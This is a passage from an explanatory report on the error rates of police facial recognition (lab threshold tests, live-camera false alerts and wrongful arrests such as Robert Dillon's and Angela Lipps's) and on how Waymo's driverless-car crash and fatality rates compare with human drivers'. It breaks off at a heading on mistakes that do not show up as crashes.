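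| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, a search for a Black woman who was not in the gallery returned at least one false match 9.9% of the time, compared with 0.4% for a Black man and 0.1% for a white woman. The test included only 60 Black women, so the 9.9% has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. The gap is clearly large, but the often-quoted ratio of almost 100 to 1 between Black and white women is unreliable, because a tiny change in the rate for white women would change it greatly.

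A threshold of 0.90 removed all the false matches, but the software then missed some volunteers who were in the gallery, and the miss rate also differed by race. It found 98% of the Asian volunteers in the gallery, 91% of the white volunteers and 87% of the Black volunteers.

In a search of stored photographs, a false match harms someone in the gallery, who may become a suspect, rather than the unknown person in the probe. People falsely matched usually share the sex and ethnicity of the person in the probe, so each group's risk depends a good deal on whom the police search for. The laboratory estimated who the top candidates in false matches would be at a threshold of 0.70 if the people in the probes had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as those arrested in England and Wales. White men would account for 29% of these top candidates and Black women for 9%, although Black women made up about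 1% of the arrests.

The real database holds about 19 million photographs, roughly 100 times as many as the test gallery. As long as false matches are rare, their number grows roughly in proportion to the size of the gallery, so the 0.2% false match rate at a threshold of 0.85 could rise to about 20%. The racial gap might also change. If the database has the same mix of people as recent arrests, it contains about six times as many photographs of Black women as the test gallery but over 400 times as many of white men, who would then have many more potential lookalikes than in the test. The laboratory percentages are strong evidence that the software performs differently across groups but a poor guide to the exact rates in police work.

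### A stricter threshold, for a month

Police chiefs imposed the stricter threshold in 2024 and dropped it a month later. It had significantly reduced the bias, according to documents obtained by Wilding and Boffey, but forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results "of limited benefit".

The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, a much larger drop than expected from the laboratory results. In the laboratory test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of the correct matches. Many of the leads that police lost may have been false. Images from shop cameras and phones may also score lower than the laboratory's clear portraits even when the match is correct, in which case the higher threshold removed many real suspects too. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, and police would need to follow up a sample of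 searches in solved cases to find out how much each mattered.

The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test suggests that it was about 0.80 or lower. The *Summary* reports that the police's setting gives an over 99% chance of finding someone who is in the gallery, and in the laboratory's figures only thresholds in that range achieve this. Those thresholds also have large differences between groups.

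The Home Office said the problem arose "in a limited set of circumstances", that people check every possible match, and that police had reissued their training and guidance. It also asked the police inspectorate to investigate. These safeguards depend on people's ability to spot a false match between two similar faces. Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, according to Wilding and Boffey, but Alvi Choudhury was arrested in Southampton two months later.

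Newer software would help. The police were using version 5.5 of Cognitec's program when version 5.9 was available, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The company said later versions had much less bias.

### The replacement

The Home Office chose an IDEMIA algorithm instead. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test with the same volunteers and custody photographs. The highest score for two different people was 3,051, and the lowest for two photographs of the same person was 3,981. Any threshold between those scores therefore gave no false matches and no misses for any group.

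Outside that range, differences reappeared. At a threshold of 2,010, false match rates were 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, though with so few volunteers this gap could be due to chance. At a threshold of 7,727, the software found 90% of the Black women in the gallery and 95% of the Black men, a statistically significant difference.

The new algorithm is clearly much better than the old one, but the range of perfect thresholds may be narrower in police work, or may not exist. A gallery of 19 million contains more close lookalikes, which would raise the highest false scores, and blurred photographs would reduce the lowest correct scores. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of this test, the police can also change the threshold later. The new algorithm's fairness will therefore depend partly on whether forces again ask for a lower threshold to get more leads. The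 Home Office planned to begin operational tests in early 2026.

### Live cameras, counted two ways

Police usually report false alerts from live facial recognition as a share of all faces scanned, while critics often report them as a share of alerts. The first row below shows January to August totals from the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), which lists every deployment in London. The second row covers a British Transport Police trial at London stations, using figures from Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026).

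| | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | False share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, January to August 2026 | About 4.0 million | About 2,370 | 13 | About 1 in 310,000 | About 0.5% |
| British Transport Police, to June 2026 | Over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | Less than 1 in 330,000 | 100% |

The two forces had almost the same rate of false alerts per face, but nearly all the Metropolitan Police's alerts were correct and the only one at the stations was wrong. The main difference is the number of people on the watchlist who walked past. Let w be the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist, h the chance that the system recognises one of them, and f the chance that it raises a false alert for anyone else. Then

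false share of alerts = f × (1 − w) / (f × (1 − w) + h × w)

Suppose facial recognition software wrongly flags 1 in 300,000 passers-by who are not on a watchlist and correctly flags 89% of those who are. If one passer-by in 2,000 is on the watchlist, 0.7% of alerts are false. If only one in 300,000 is, 53% of alerts are false, even though the software is just as accurate.

A passer-by can take comfort from a false alert rate of 1 in 310,000, but an officer who has just received an alert needs to know what share of alerts are wrong, because the people who didn't trigger one are no longer relevant. That share also helps show whether a deployment is worthwhile. By September the station trial had scanned more than 500,000 faces and cost £320,000, with one false match and no arrests directly from the cameras, according to *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026).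 The fixed cameras in Croydon also produced one false alert from a similar number of faces, but they led to 173 arrests, according to *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* (Biometric Update).

Old figures can misrepresent today's systems. Canmetin and colleagues cite an independent review of the Metropolitan Police's early trials, which could confirm only 8 of 42 matches as correct. South West Londoner reports that false alerts fell from 87.5% of the force's alerts in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025.

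The remaining false alerts may still fall disproportionately on Black people, who were involved in eight of the force's ten false alerts in the year to September 2025. The force, quoted by the BBC, considers the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. But significance depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If half were, chance alone would produce eight or more such alerts out of ten about 5% of the time. If the share was 13.5%, as in London's population, the probability would be less than one in 100,000. The imbalance is too large to dismiss just because there were only ten cases, but it doesn't prove that the software is biased. Cameras often operate in areas with more Black residents than average, and the mix of people on the watchlist also affects who is wrongly flagged.

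A controlled test can separate the software's behaviour from the choice of location. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used video of volunteers walking past police cameras in London and Cardiff, typically ten times each. The software tested is different from the Metropolitan Police's. At a threshold of 55, which police have used in some deployments, the expected rate was one false alert per 5,700 faces with a watchlist of 18,000 people, and one per 57,000 with a watchlist of 1,800. With the larger watchlist, four million faces would produce about 700 false alerts, compared with the 13 in London, so the choice of software and threshold makes a large difference.

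The laboratory called the Corsight system equitable at a threshold of 55 because differences between groups were not statistically significant. This is weak evidence of fairness, because the whole test produced only seven false alerts at that threshold, involving three people, none of them white. At a threshold of 50, the differences were significant. With a watchlist of 18,000, the expected rate for Black women was about one false alert per 375 faces, well above the maximum of one in 1,000 that police guidance suggests for most situations. With a watchlist of 1,800, the rate was about one in 3,700, and the laboratory judged the software equitable at the same threshold.

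Police records of live deployments can't show how many wanted people the cameras missed, because nobody knows which wanted people walked past. In the Corsight test, with the threshold set at 55, the system failed to recognise volunteers on 11% of their walks past the cameras, even though the volunteers were not trying to hide their faces. The miss rate ranged from 7% on one day at Piccadilly Circus to 16% on one day in Oxford Street.

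## Do people catch false face matches?

Police forces that use facial recognition usually say that a match is only a lead, which officers must check before they arrest anyone. Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, have had such a rule since 2022. It calls search results "strictly investigative leads" and tells officers to decide for themselves who the person is, according to *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), which the ACLU of Florida, a civil liberties group, filed on behalf of a man wrongly arrested there. The Home Office gave a similar assurance about Britain's custody database. The safeguard works only if the person checking can see that two similar faces belong to different people, or finds other evidence that rules the suspect out. Psychologists have found that people are poor at comparing such faces.

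### Choosing from eight lookalikes

In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) recreated a task that Australian passport officers do to catch fraud. Participants saw a photograph from a passport application and the eight most similar faces that Cognitec software had found in a database of more than a million. In half the trials, the researchers replaced one of the eight with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had to pick out the applicant or say that none of the eight was the same person.

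With 18 seconds for each list, 48 untrained people were right 47.6% of the time, and 24 passport officers who checked such lists at work were right 48.1% of the time. Officers with more years of service did no better. Someone who answered "none" every time would have scored 50% but would never have caught a fraud. Lack of time doesn't seem to explain the poor results, because 36 students with no time limit on each list scored between 39% and 45%, depending on the applicant's age.

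Seven specialist examiners, who had more training and spent much of their day comparing faces, were right 69.1% of the time. They picked the wrong person less often than the others did, but missed the applicant about as often. With so few examiners, the study can't show whether they had learned the skill or had always been good at it.

The search itself makes the task hard. White and colleagues describe an older study in which people looked for a face among ten photographs that researchers had selected from a much smaller collection, and were wrong about 30% of the time. The passport photographs were taken years apart, which makes the same person harder to recognise, but ageing can't explain why people also did badly when the applicant wasn't on the list. White and colleagues suggest that a search of a million faces finds strangers who look more alike than any in a small collection. The software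 discards everyone who looks clearly different, so the strangers on an officer's candidate list all resemble the applicant.

People also tend to struggle with the same faces as the software. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) compared people's accuracy on 168 pairs of photographs with a modern algorithm's similarity scores. When both photographs showed the same person, people did better on pairs with higher scores (a correlation of 0.56). When the photographs showed different people, people did worse on pairs with higher scores, though the correlation was weaker (−0.27). A person therefore has some chance of noticing a false match, but a smaller chance than their accuracy on ordinary pairs would suggest.

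### When the software answers first

An officer usually knows what the software found before looking at the faces. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) tested whether this matters. The study asked 376 paid volunteers in Maryland to judge whether the two faces in each of 12 difficult pairs belonged to the same person, and analysed the answers of 343 of them. Some volunteers saw a label on each pair that was presented as the decision of a computer or another person. Each pair was labelled "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people" for the other half, so the labels contained no information about the correct answer.

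| Label | Two people wrongly judged to be the same | One person correctly recognised |
|---|---|---|
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| No label | 19% | 70% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The labels changed how similar two faces had to look before volunteers called them a match, much as police can change the threshold on their software. The labels didn't make volunteers worse at telling faces apart. Labels from a computer and from a person swayed volunteers equally, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces than distrusted a computer's.

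Carragher and Hancock gave people much better advice. In their first experiment, participants judged 84 pairs of faces alone and then another 84. For the second set, some participants also saw answers from simulated software, which the researchers truthfully told them would be right 97.6% of the time. The accuracy of the 53 people who had this help rose from 75.5% to 83.5%, while the 46 who didn't stayed at about 75%. Those with help would have scored 14 points higher if they had copied every answer, because they overruled many correct ones. They also accepted some wrong ones.

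In the last experiment, one version of the software made mistakes only on pairs that almost everyone gets right alone. Participants still failed to correct enof these mistakes, and scored 82.9%, compared with 90.5% for the software alone. But they weren't simply obeying the software, since other participants' accuracy didn't fall when they got help from software that was right only 55% of the time. People seem able to tell roughly how good the software is overall, but not when it is wrong. Combining separate judgements from a person and an algorithm can work better, but these participants saw the algorithm's answer before giving their own.

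Police software may also display a score or a candidate's criminal record. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025), 149 people online saw a photograph of a robber and three lookalikes, none of whom was the robber. The researchers randomly gave the three men confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the man with 98 as looking more like the robber than the man with 84 did (4.2 compared with 3.2 on a seven-point scale). But the scores didn't affect whom they accused. About 74% accused one of the men, and they chose the three almost equally often.

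In a second search, the researchers randomly described one man as having committed similar crimes, one as having been in prison during the robbery, and one as a former member of the Coast Guard. Of the 84 people who accused somebody in this search, 51% chose the man who had supposedly committed similar crimes, 26% the man who had supposedly been in prison, and 23% the man described as a former Coast Guard member. Most participants failed a test of what they remembered from the descriptions, so some may not have read them closely. The search with scores used white faces and the one with descriptions used Black faces, so the experiment can't show whether a criminal record sways people more than a score does.

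### Laboratories and police stations

Comparing faces is probably harder for police than for the participants in these experiments. Images from security cameras are often worse than passport photographs, and candidate lists can contain dozens of faces. Training is also inconsistent. Stewart and Kukucka cite an official report that only 5% of FBI agents who used facial recognition had completed formal training. But detectives can take days over a comparison, and the real consequences of a mistake might make them more careful. The experiments used older software or simulated answers, and only the passport study used realistic candidate lists. The exact error rates from these experiments therefore don't apply to any particular police force.

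The biggest difference is that participants had little information besides the faces, while a detective can find out where a suspect was on the day of the crime. The poor laboratory results show that police shouldn't treat a second look at the faces as strong evidence, but they don't show that most false matches lead to arrests.

### How a false match contaminates a line-up

Detectives often check a match by showing a witness the suspect's photograph among pictures of people known to be innocent, called fillers. This works badly when software has chosen the suspect for looking like the culprit. Police select fillers who look like the suspect, so a wrongly matched suspect will often look more like the culprit than any filler does. A witness with a good memory of the culprit may then pick the innocent suspect.

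The effect on the evidence can be large. After a witness picks the suspect,

odds of guilt = earlier odds × (chance of picking a guilty suspect / chance of picking an innocent one)

Suppose a face match has a 50% chance of being right, and a witness would pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time. If the witness would pick an innocent suspect only 10% of the time, a pick raises the chance of guilt to 86%. If the innocent suspect is a close lookalike whom the witness would pick 50% of the time, a pick raises the chance of guilt only to 55%. The witness may sound equally certain in both cases.

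The ACLU of Florida counts 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States after false matches. In more than half of them, a witness had picked the wrongly matched person from a line-up.

### Robert Dillon

On 2 November 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. In August 2024, police arrested Robert Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers. Prosecutors dropped all the charges two months later. News4JAX's *Fort Myers man sues Jax Beach police, JSO after AI facial recognition* (2026) reports that further investigation had shown he was the wrong man. The details in the table are allegations from Dillon's lawsuit, not findings by a court.

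| Date | What happened, according to the lawsuit | What could have stopped the error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 November 2023 | An officer used his phone to photograph a screen showing the security video. The suspect's face was partly in shadow and turned from the camera. | Copying the original video to get a clearer image |
| 9 November | The restaurant's manager told the investigator that the man was a regular customer. | Checking older video and orders made through the restaurant's app |
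| 15 December | A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a search and reported a "93% match" with Dillon. | Warning that the image was poor and passing on the other candidates |
| 15 December | Dillon told the investigator by phone that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. | Looking for the scar in the video |
| 10 January 2024 | The manager picked Dillon from six photographs. Nobody showed them to the girl. | Recognising that the line-up might only repeat the software's error |
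| 12 January | A search of number-plate cameras found no trace of Dillon's two vehicles in the county around the day of the crime. | Checking phone or bank records to see where he had been |
| 31 July to 1 August | The investigator requested a warrant without mentioning the phone call, the number-plate search or the regular visits. A judge signed it. | A supervisor, prosecutor or judge asking what evidence there was besides Dillon's face |

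The number-plate search didn't clear Dillon, because he could have taken a route without cameras or travelled in someone else's car. The distance was stronger evidence, since someone is unlikely to be a regular customer at a McDonald's 300 miles from home. The investigator had all this information by mid-January 2024, more than six months before he asked for the warrant. The warrant request described the man the manager picked as the one the software had identified, which made a single error look like two pieces of evidence.

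Dillon spent a night in jail and put up his truck as security for his bail. Jacksonville Beach police said the decision to go ahead with a warrant belonged solely to the state prosecutor's office. T.K. Waters, the sheriff whose office ran the search, said he would "probably kick you out of my office" if you offered him a facial recognition hit as grounds for an arrest. After Dillon sued, the Jacksonville Beach force, on legal advice, declined to comment, and the two sheriffs' offices he is suing did not respond to questions, according to Jacksonville Today's *Faulty facial recognition leads to lawsuit after Jacksonville Beach arrest* (2026).

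The force had told officers not to rely solely on the software. But Dillon's lawyers say its rule didn't specify what other evidence officers needed, so an officer could easily have thought a line-up was enough.

### Angela Lipps

Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent more than five months in jail after police linked her to bank frauds around Fargo, North Dakota. A woman had used a fake military ID to withdraw thousands of dollars, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026). Police in neighbouring West Fargo searched for the face on a fake ID, and their software returned a photograph of Lipps from social media. Someone could first have stopped the error here, because a fake ID can carry anybody's photograph and even a correct match wouldn't have shown who was in the bank.

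West Fargo police passed the lead to Fargo, where a detective compared the bank's security video with Lipps's social media and driving licence photographs, then requested a warrant. Lipps's lawyers say she differed from the woman in the video in build, facial features and tattoos, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). The detective was comparing the video with a face that software had already chosen for its similarity to a suspect's ID. He could have checked where Lipps was at the time. Her bank records later showed that she had been in Tennessee, according to her lawsuit.

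Someone in Fargo could have questioned Lipps soon after officers arrested her in July 2025. According to Kramer, in *Attorney discusses potential lawsuit after Tennessee grandmother jailed by facial recognition error*, an email shows that six Fargo detectives learned of the arrest that month, almost five months before the department says it knew. Tennessee held Lipps for the first few months while it dealt with alleged probation violations in an unrelated case, so the false match may not account for all her time in jail. She was then moved to North Dakota, where she couldn't pay bail of $100,000.

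Police, prosecutors and a judge agreed to dismiss the charges on 23 December, and Lipps went free the next day. FOX 35 Orlando's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case* reports that the dismissal was "without prejudice", which means prosecutors could bring the charges again.

Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, at first defended the investigation. In March 2026 he said police still didn't know what involvement Lipps had, if any (WDAY Radio, *Chief Zibolski believes no mistakes were made in the Angela Lipps investigation*). About a week later he admitted that the department had made mistakes (Ratanpal, MPR News, 2026). He had found no sign of malice and blamed "maybe a lack of knowledge or maybe an oversight" (KFGO, *Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation*, 2026).

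Zibolski also issued a temporary order with five requirements, listed in Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026). For example, commanders had to approve and record searches, and detectives could use only state or federal search services. None of the requirements specified what other evidence detectives needed before an arrest. A permanent policy replaced the order within days.

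Lipps sued the city and the detective for $10 million in September 2026. The city denies all her allegations and has asked the court to dismiss the case, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

### How many wrongful arrests?

Published counts of wrongful arrests varied widely within a single week. On 10 June 2026, the ACLU gave a figure of 15, and CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reported "over a dozen". Two days later, News4JAX reported more than two dozen since 2019, attributing the figure to Dillon's lawyers, who had just put the number at 15 in court. The figure of 15 is easier to check because the complaint names the people involved.

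The true number is almost certainly higher than 15, because a case becomes known only if the suspect learns about the search and somebody publicises it. Alvi Choudhury, the engineer arrested in Southampton, found out about his match only after he complained. Maryland police had Kimberlee Williams arrested in Oklahoma in June 2021, but her case did not become public until April 2026. Some innocent people may also plead guilty or be convicted, and their arrests would not be counted as wrongful.

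Nobody can calculate a reliable rate of wrongful arrests either. The Florida system that produced Dillon's match handles more than 8,000 searches a month, but calculating a rate would require knowing how many arrests followed a match and how many of those were wrong. The known cases also include only failed checks, because when an officer correctly rejects a false match, there is no arrest for a journalist or lawyer to discover. The fifteen known cases could therefore be rare exceptions among many successful checks, or a small part of a much larger problem.

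### Detroit before and after its rule

Three of the 15 known arrests took place in Detroit, where police arrested Michael Oliver in July 2019, Robert Williams in January 2020 and Porcha Woodruff in February 2023, each after a false match and a line-up. Williams, whom police accused of stealing watches from a shop, spent about 30 hours in custody. The security contractor who picked him from the line-up had watched the shop's video but had not witnessed the theft.

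Williams sued, and in June 2024 the city agreed to new rules in a settlement. Detroit police can no longer arrest someone based on just a face match, or just a match followed by a line-up. They need independent evidence that connects the suspect to the crime.

The ACLU's list contains no Detroit arrest after Woodruff's, which is encouraging, but two years is a short time to judge the rule. Detroit had three known cases in the five years before the settlement, or 0.6 a year. At that rate, two years without a case would happen by chance about 30% of the time. Some recent arrests may also not be public yet.

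A better reason to expect the rule to help is that it requires evidence that doesn't depend on the suspect's face, so police can't arrest someone just because a witness repeats the software's mistake. Under Detroit's rule, police could not have arrested Dillon on the match and line-up alone.

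## Are driverless cars safer than human drivers?

On the city streets where Waymo operates, its driverless cars crash much less often than human drivers do. There is far less evidence about deaths and freeway driving, and almost none about other companies. Since 2021, companies that run driverless cars on American roads have had to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The record of mistakes is therefore much fuller than it is for face searches, where nobody knows how often a search ends in a wrongful arrest.

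### How the car decides

A driverless car repeats three steps many times a second. In the perception step, software combines data from cameras, radar and usually lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) to estimate what objects are nearby, where they are and how fast they are moving. In the prediction step, it estimates how likely each object is to take each of several paths. For example, it might give a cyclist a 90% chance of riding straight on and a 10% chance of swerving round a parked van. In the planning step, it compares possible manoeuvres and picks the one with the lowest expected penalty, based on collision risk, broken traffic rules, delay and discomfort.

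Each step can fail. The sensors may miss a child behind a van, or the software may detect her but wrongly predict that she will stay on the pavement. The software may also detect and predict correctly but choose the wrong action, for example because it has not learned that drivers must wait for a school bus with flashing red lights.

A mistake in one step can also cause a mistake in a later one. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her, and its software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car then pulled over, as it would after a minor collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. Some newer systems combine the three steps in one large neural network, which can make it harder for engineers to work out what went wrong.

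### From 1,692 reports to 64 crashes

The most useful independent study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared driverless cars' crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 with human drivers' crashes in the same areas.

People mostly tell the police about crashes that hurt someone or do substantial damage, and they often don't report even those. But until June 2025, driverless car companies had to report almost any contact to NHTSA, including a car scraping its underside while turning into a car park. To make the two sets of records comparable, the researchers read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it, ignoring damage to expensive sensors.

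| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Federal records of crashes involving Level 4 cars | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents, after removing duplicates | 977 |
| Real crashes on public roads with the automation on | 736 |
| Crashes a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to police | 159 |
| Those involving Waymo | 89 |
| Those in which the Waymo had no human driver | 64 |

Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver in that period and had 1.28 of these crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval (a range that allows for chance) of 60% to 75%.

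| City | Waymo's driverless miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

The Austin result is very weak evidence either way, because human drivers would also have had about two crashes over that distance. In San Francisco they would have had about 38, compared with Waymo's 25. Because these numbers are small, the true reduction there could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 58%. The overall result isn't explained by which cities Waymo drove in most. At each city's human crash rate, people driving the same miles as Waymo would have had about 192 crashes in total, three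 times as many as Waymo had.

This result depends on the researchers' judgement about which crashes to count. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 of the 736 incidents. Counting all 372 would make Waymo's crash rate 83% higher than the human rate, while counting only the 25 that the researchers were confident about would make it 88% lower. Waymo's advantage would disappear if the researchers had wrongly rejected about 130 of the 308 Waymo incidents they left out. That seems unlikely, because only 16% of all the incidents they rejected, including those not involving Waymo's driverless cars, showed any sign of police involvement.

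### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes a similar comparison, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million driverless miles in five areas. The table gives crash counts calculated from Waymo's published percentages. The ranges in the last column account for chance but not for errors in the human benchmark.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
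| Someone seriously injured or killed | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| An airbag inflated in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

These figures come from Waymo, which has an interest in the answer, but it publishes the crash list and mileage behind them, so outsiders can check the calculations. It has also had its methods peer-reviewed. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, where injury crashes were 96% less common (95% interval 87% to 99%) and crashes that set off an airbag were 91% less common (76% to 98%). None of the 11 crash types examined was significantly more common for Waymo.

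Rear-end collisions have fallen much less. In Waymo's latest data they make up almost half of its injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of the injury crashes expected from human drivers. Usually another vehicle hits the Waymo from behind. Among two-vehicle crashes, Teoh and colleagues counted only two in which a driverless Waymo ran into the other vehicle and 13 in which the other vehicle ran into the Waymo.

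Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found the same pattern across companies. In the more serious rear-end crashes, other vehicles hit driverless cars about eight times as often as driverless cars hit them. Sudden braking could explain some of this, because a car that stops for no obvious reason is easier to hit. But people drive into Waymos no more often per mile than they drive into each other, and perhaps less often, so such braking doesn't seem to have made rear-end crashes more common overall.

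### Safer than which driver?

Critics and supporters of driverless cars often disagree about what counts as a fair human benchmark, partly because some human crashes go unreported. NHTSA estimates that people fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo divides the recorded human rate by 0.68, which raises it by almost half. With this correction, Waymo's cars show an 82% reduction in injury crashes; without it, the reduction is about 74%. The airbag figures also show an 82% reduction, with no such correction.

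Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. Unreported crashes explain only a small part of this gap. Most of the rest is probably due to the streets each benchmark covers. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which are often dense and have more crashes.

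Waymo's approach is fairer in principle, but it relies on estimates of how much people drive in each small area. With the lower benchmark, Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco would be 47% below that of human drivers instead of 90%. That comparison understates Waymo's advantage because the company's own count includes injuries that nobody reported to the police. The choice of benchmark therefore greatly affects the size of Waymo's advantage there but doesn't remove it.

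Waymo's cars also use slower roads. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes, though police hadn't recorded a limit for almost a quarter of the human ones. Slower crashes tend to be less harmful, so Waymo's injury record may overstate how safely its cars drive. Both studies leave out freeways, where Waymo had driven little or not at all.

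The Waymo was also empty in 31 of the 64 crashes, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang estimated that this explains about 42% of the gap in how often driverless and human crashes injure someone. It can't explain the gap in airbag deployments, since airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car.

Most of these comparisons use the average crash rate for human drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Someone choosing between a Waymo and driving home sober might want a comparison with sober, attentive drivers instead. There is no reliable crash rate for that group, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. To match Waymo in the IIHS study, they would need to crash less than a third as often as the average driver.

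Driving a newer car doesn't seem to close much of the safety gap between human drivers and Waymo's driverless cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study that the insurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo, covering insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 86% and 90% fewer than people driving the latest cars.

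Waymo's results don't show that driverless cars in general are safe. The IIHS study found 50 crashes involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, that people might have reported to police. But IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so nobody outside the other companies can calculate their crash rates. Waymo's results also don't apply to Tesla robotaxis that carry a human supervisor.

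### Why deaths are hard to compare

Fatal crashes are so rare that even a fleet with no deaths needs to drive a very long way before anyone can conclude much. Suppose a fleet causes deaths at a true rate of r per mile. It has a (1 − r) chance of getting through one mile without a death, so its chance of getting through n miles is (1 − r)^n, or very nearly e^(−rn). The upper 95% bound is the value of r at which a clean record would still have a 5% chance:

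e^(−rn) = 0.05

rn = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3

r ≈ 3/n

If a driverless fleet travels n miles without a death, its true death rate per mile is probably below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. About 1.2 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States in 2024, so a fleet would need to drive 3/(1.2/100 million), or 250 million miles, without a death to show that its rate was lower.

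Waymo has driven further than that, but people have died in crashes involving its cars. According to Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such cases, the first fatal crash involving a car with nobody inside was in San Francisco in January 2025. In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and a hit-and-run driver then ran him over (Boing Boing, 2025). In August 2026 a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026).

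The national death rate is also a poor comparison for these cases. It includes freeways and country roads, and it counts deaths rather than vehicles in fatal crashes, so a two-car collision that kills one person counts once instead of twice. The IIHS data allow a closer comparison. Human drivers in Waymo's cities were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles away from freeways, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have been involved in about six over the 271 million miles Waymo had driven by June 2026.

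Waymo had at least two. The rule of three no longer applies once a death has happened, but the same reasoning gives a larger number in place of three:

| Fatal crashes so far | Number that replaces three | Miles needed to show a rate below 2.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 136 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 215 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 286 million |
| 3 | 7.8 | 352 million |

With two fatal crashes, 271 million miles falls just short of the 286 million needed. Waymo was driving more than four million miles a week by June (Waymo, 2026), so it soon passed that target, but the Dallas crash raises it to about 352 million. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles to report deaths separately.

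The comparison includes crashes regardless of who was at fault. According to accounts of the Tempe and Dallas crashes, neither began with a mistake by the Waymo. But the figure for human drivers also includes many who did nothing wrong, so it would be unfair to exclude blameless crashes only for Waymo.

### Mistakes that don't show up as crashes

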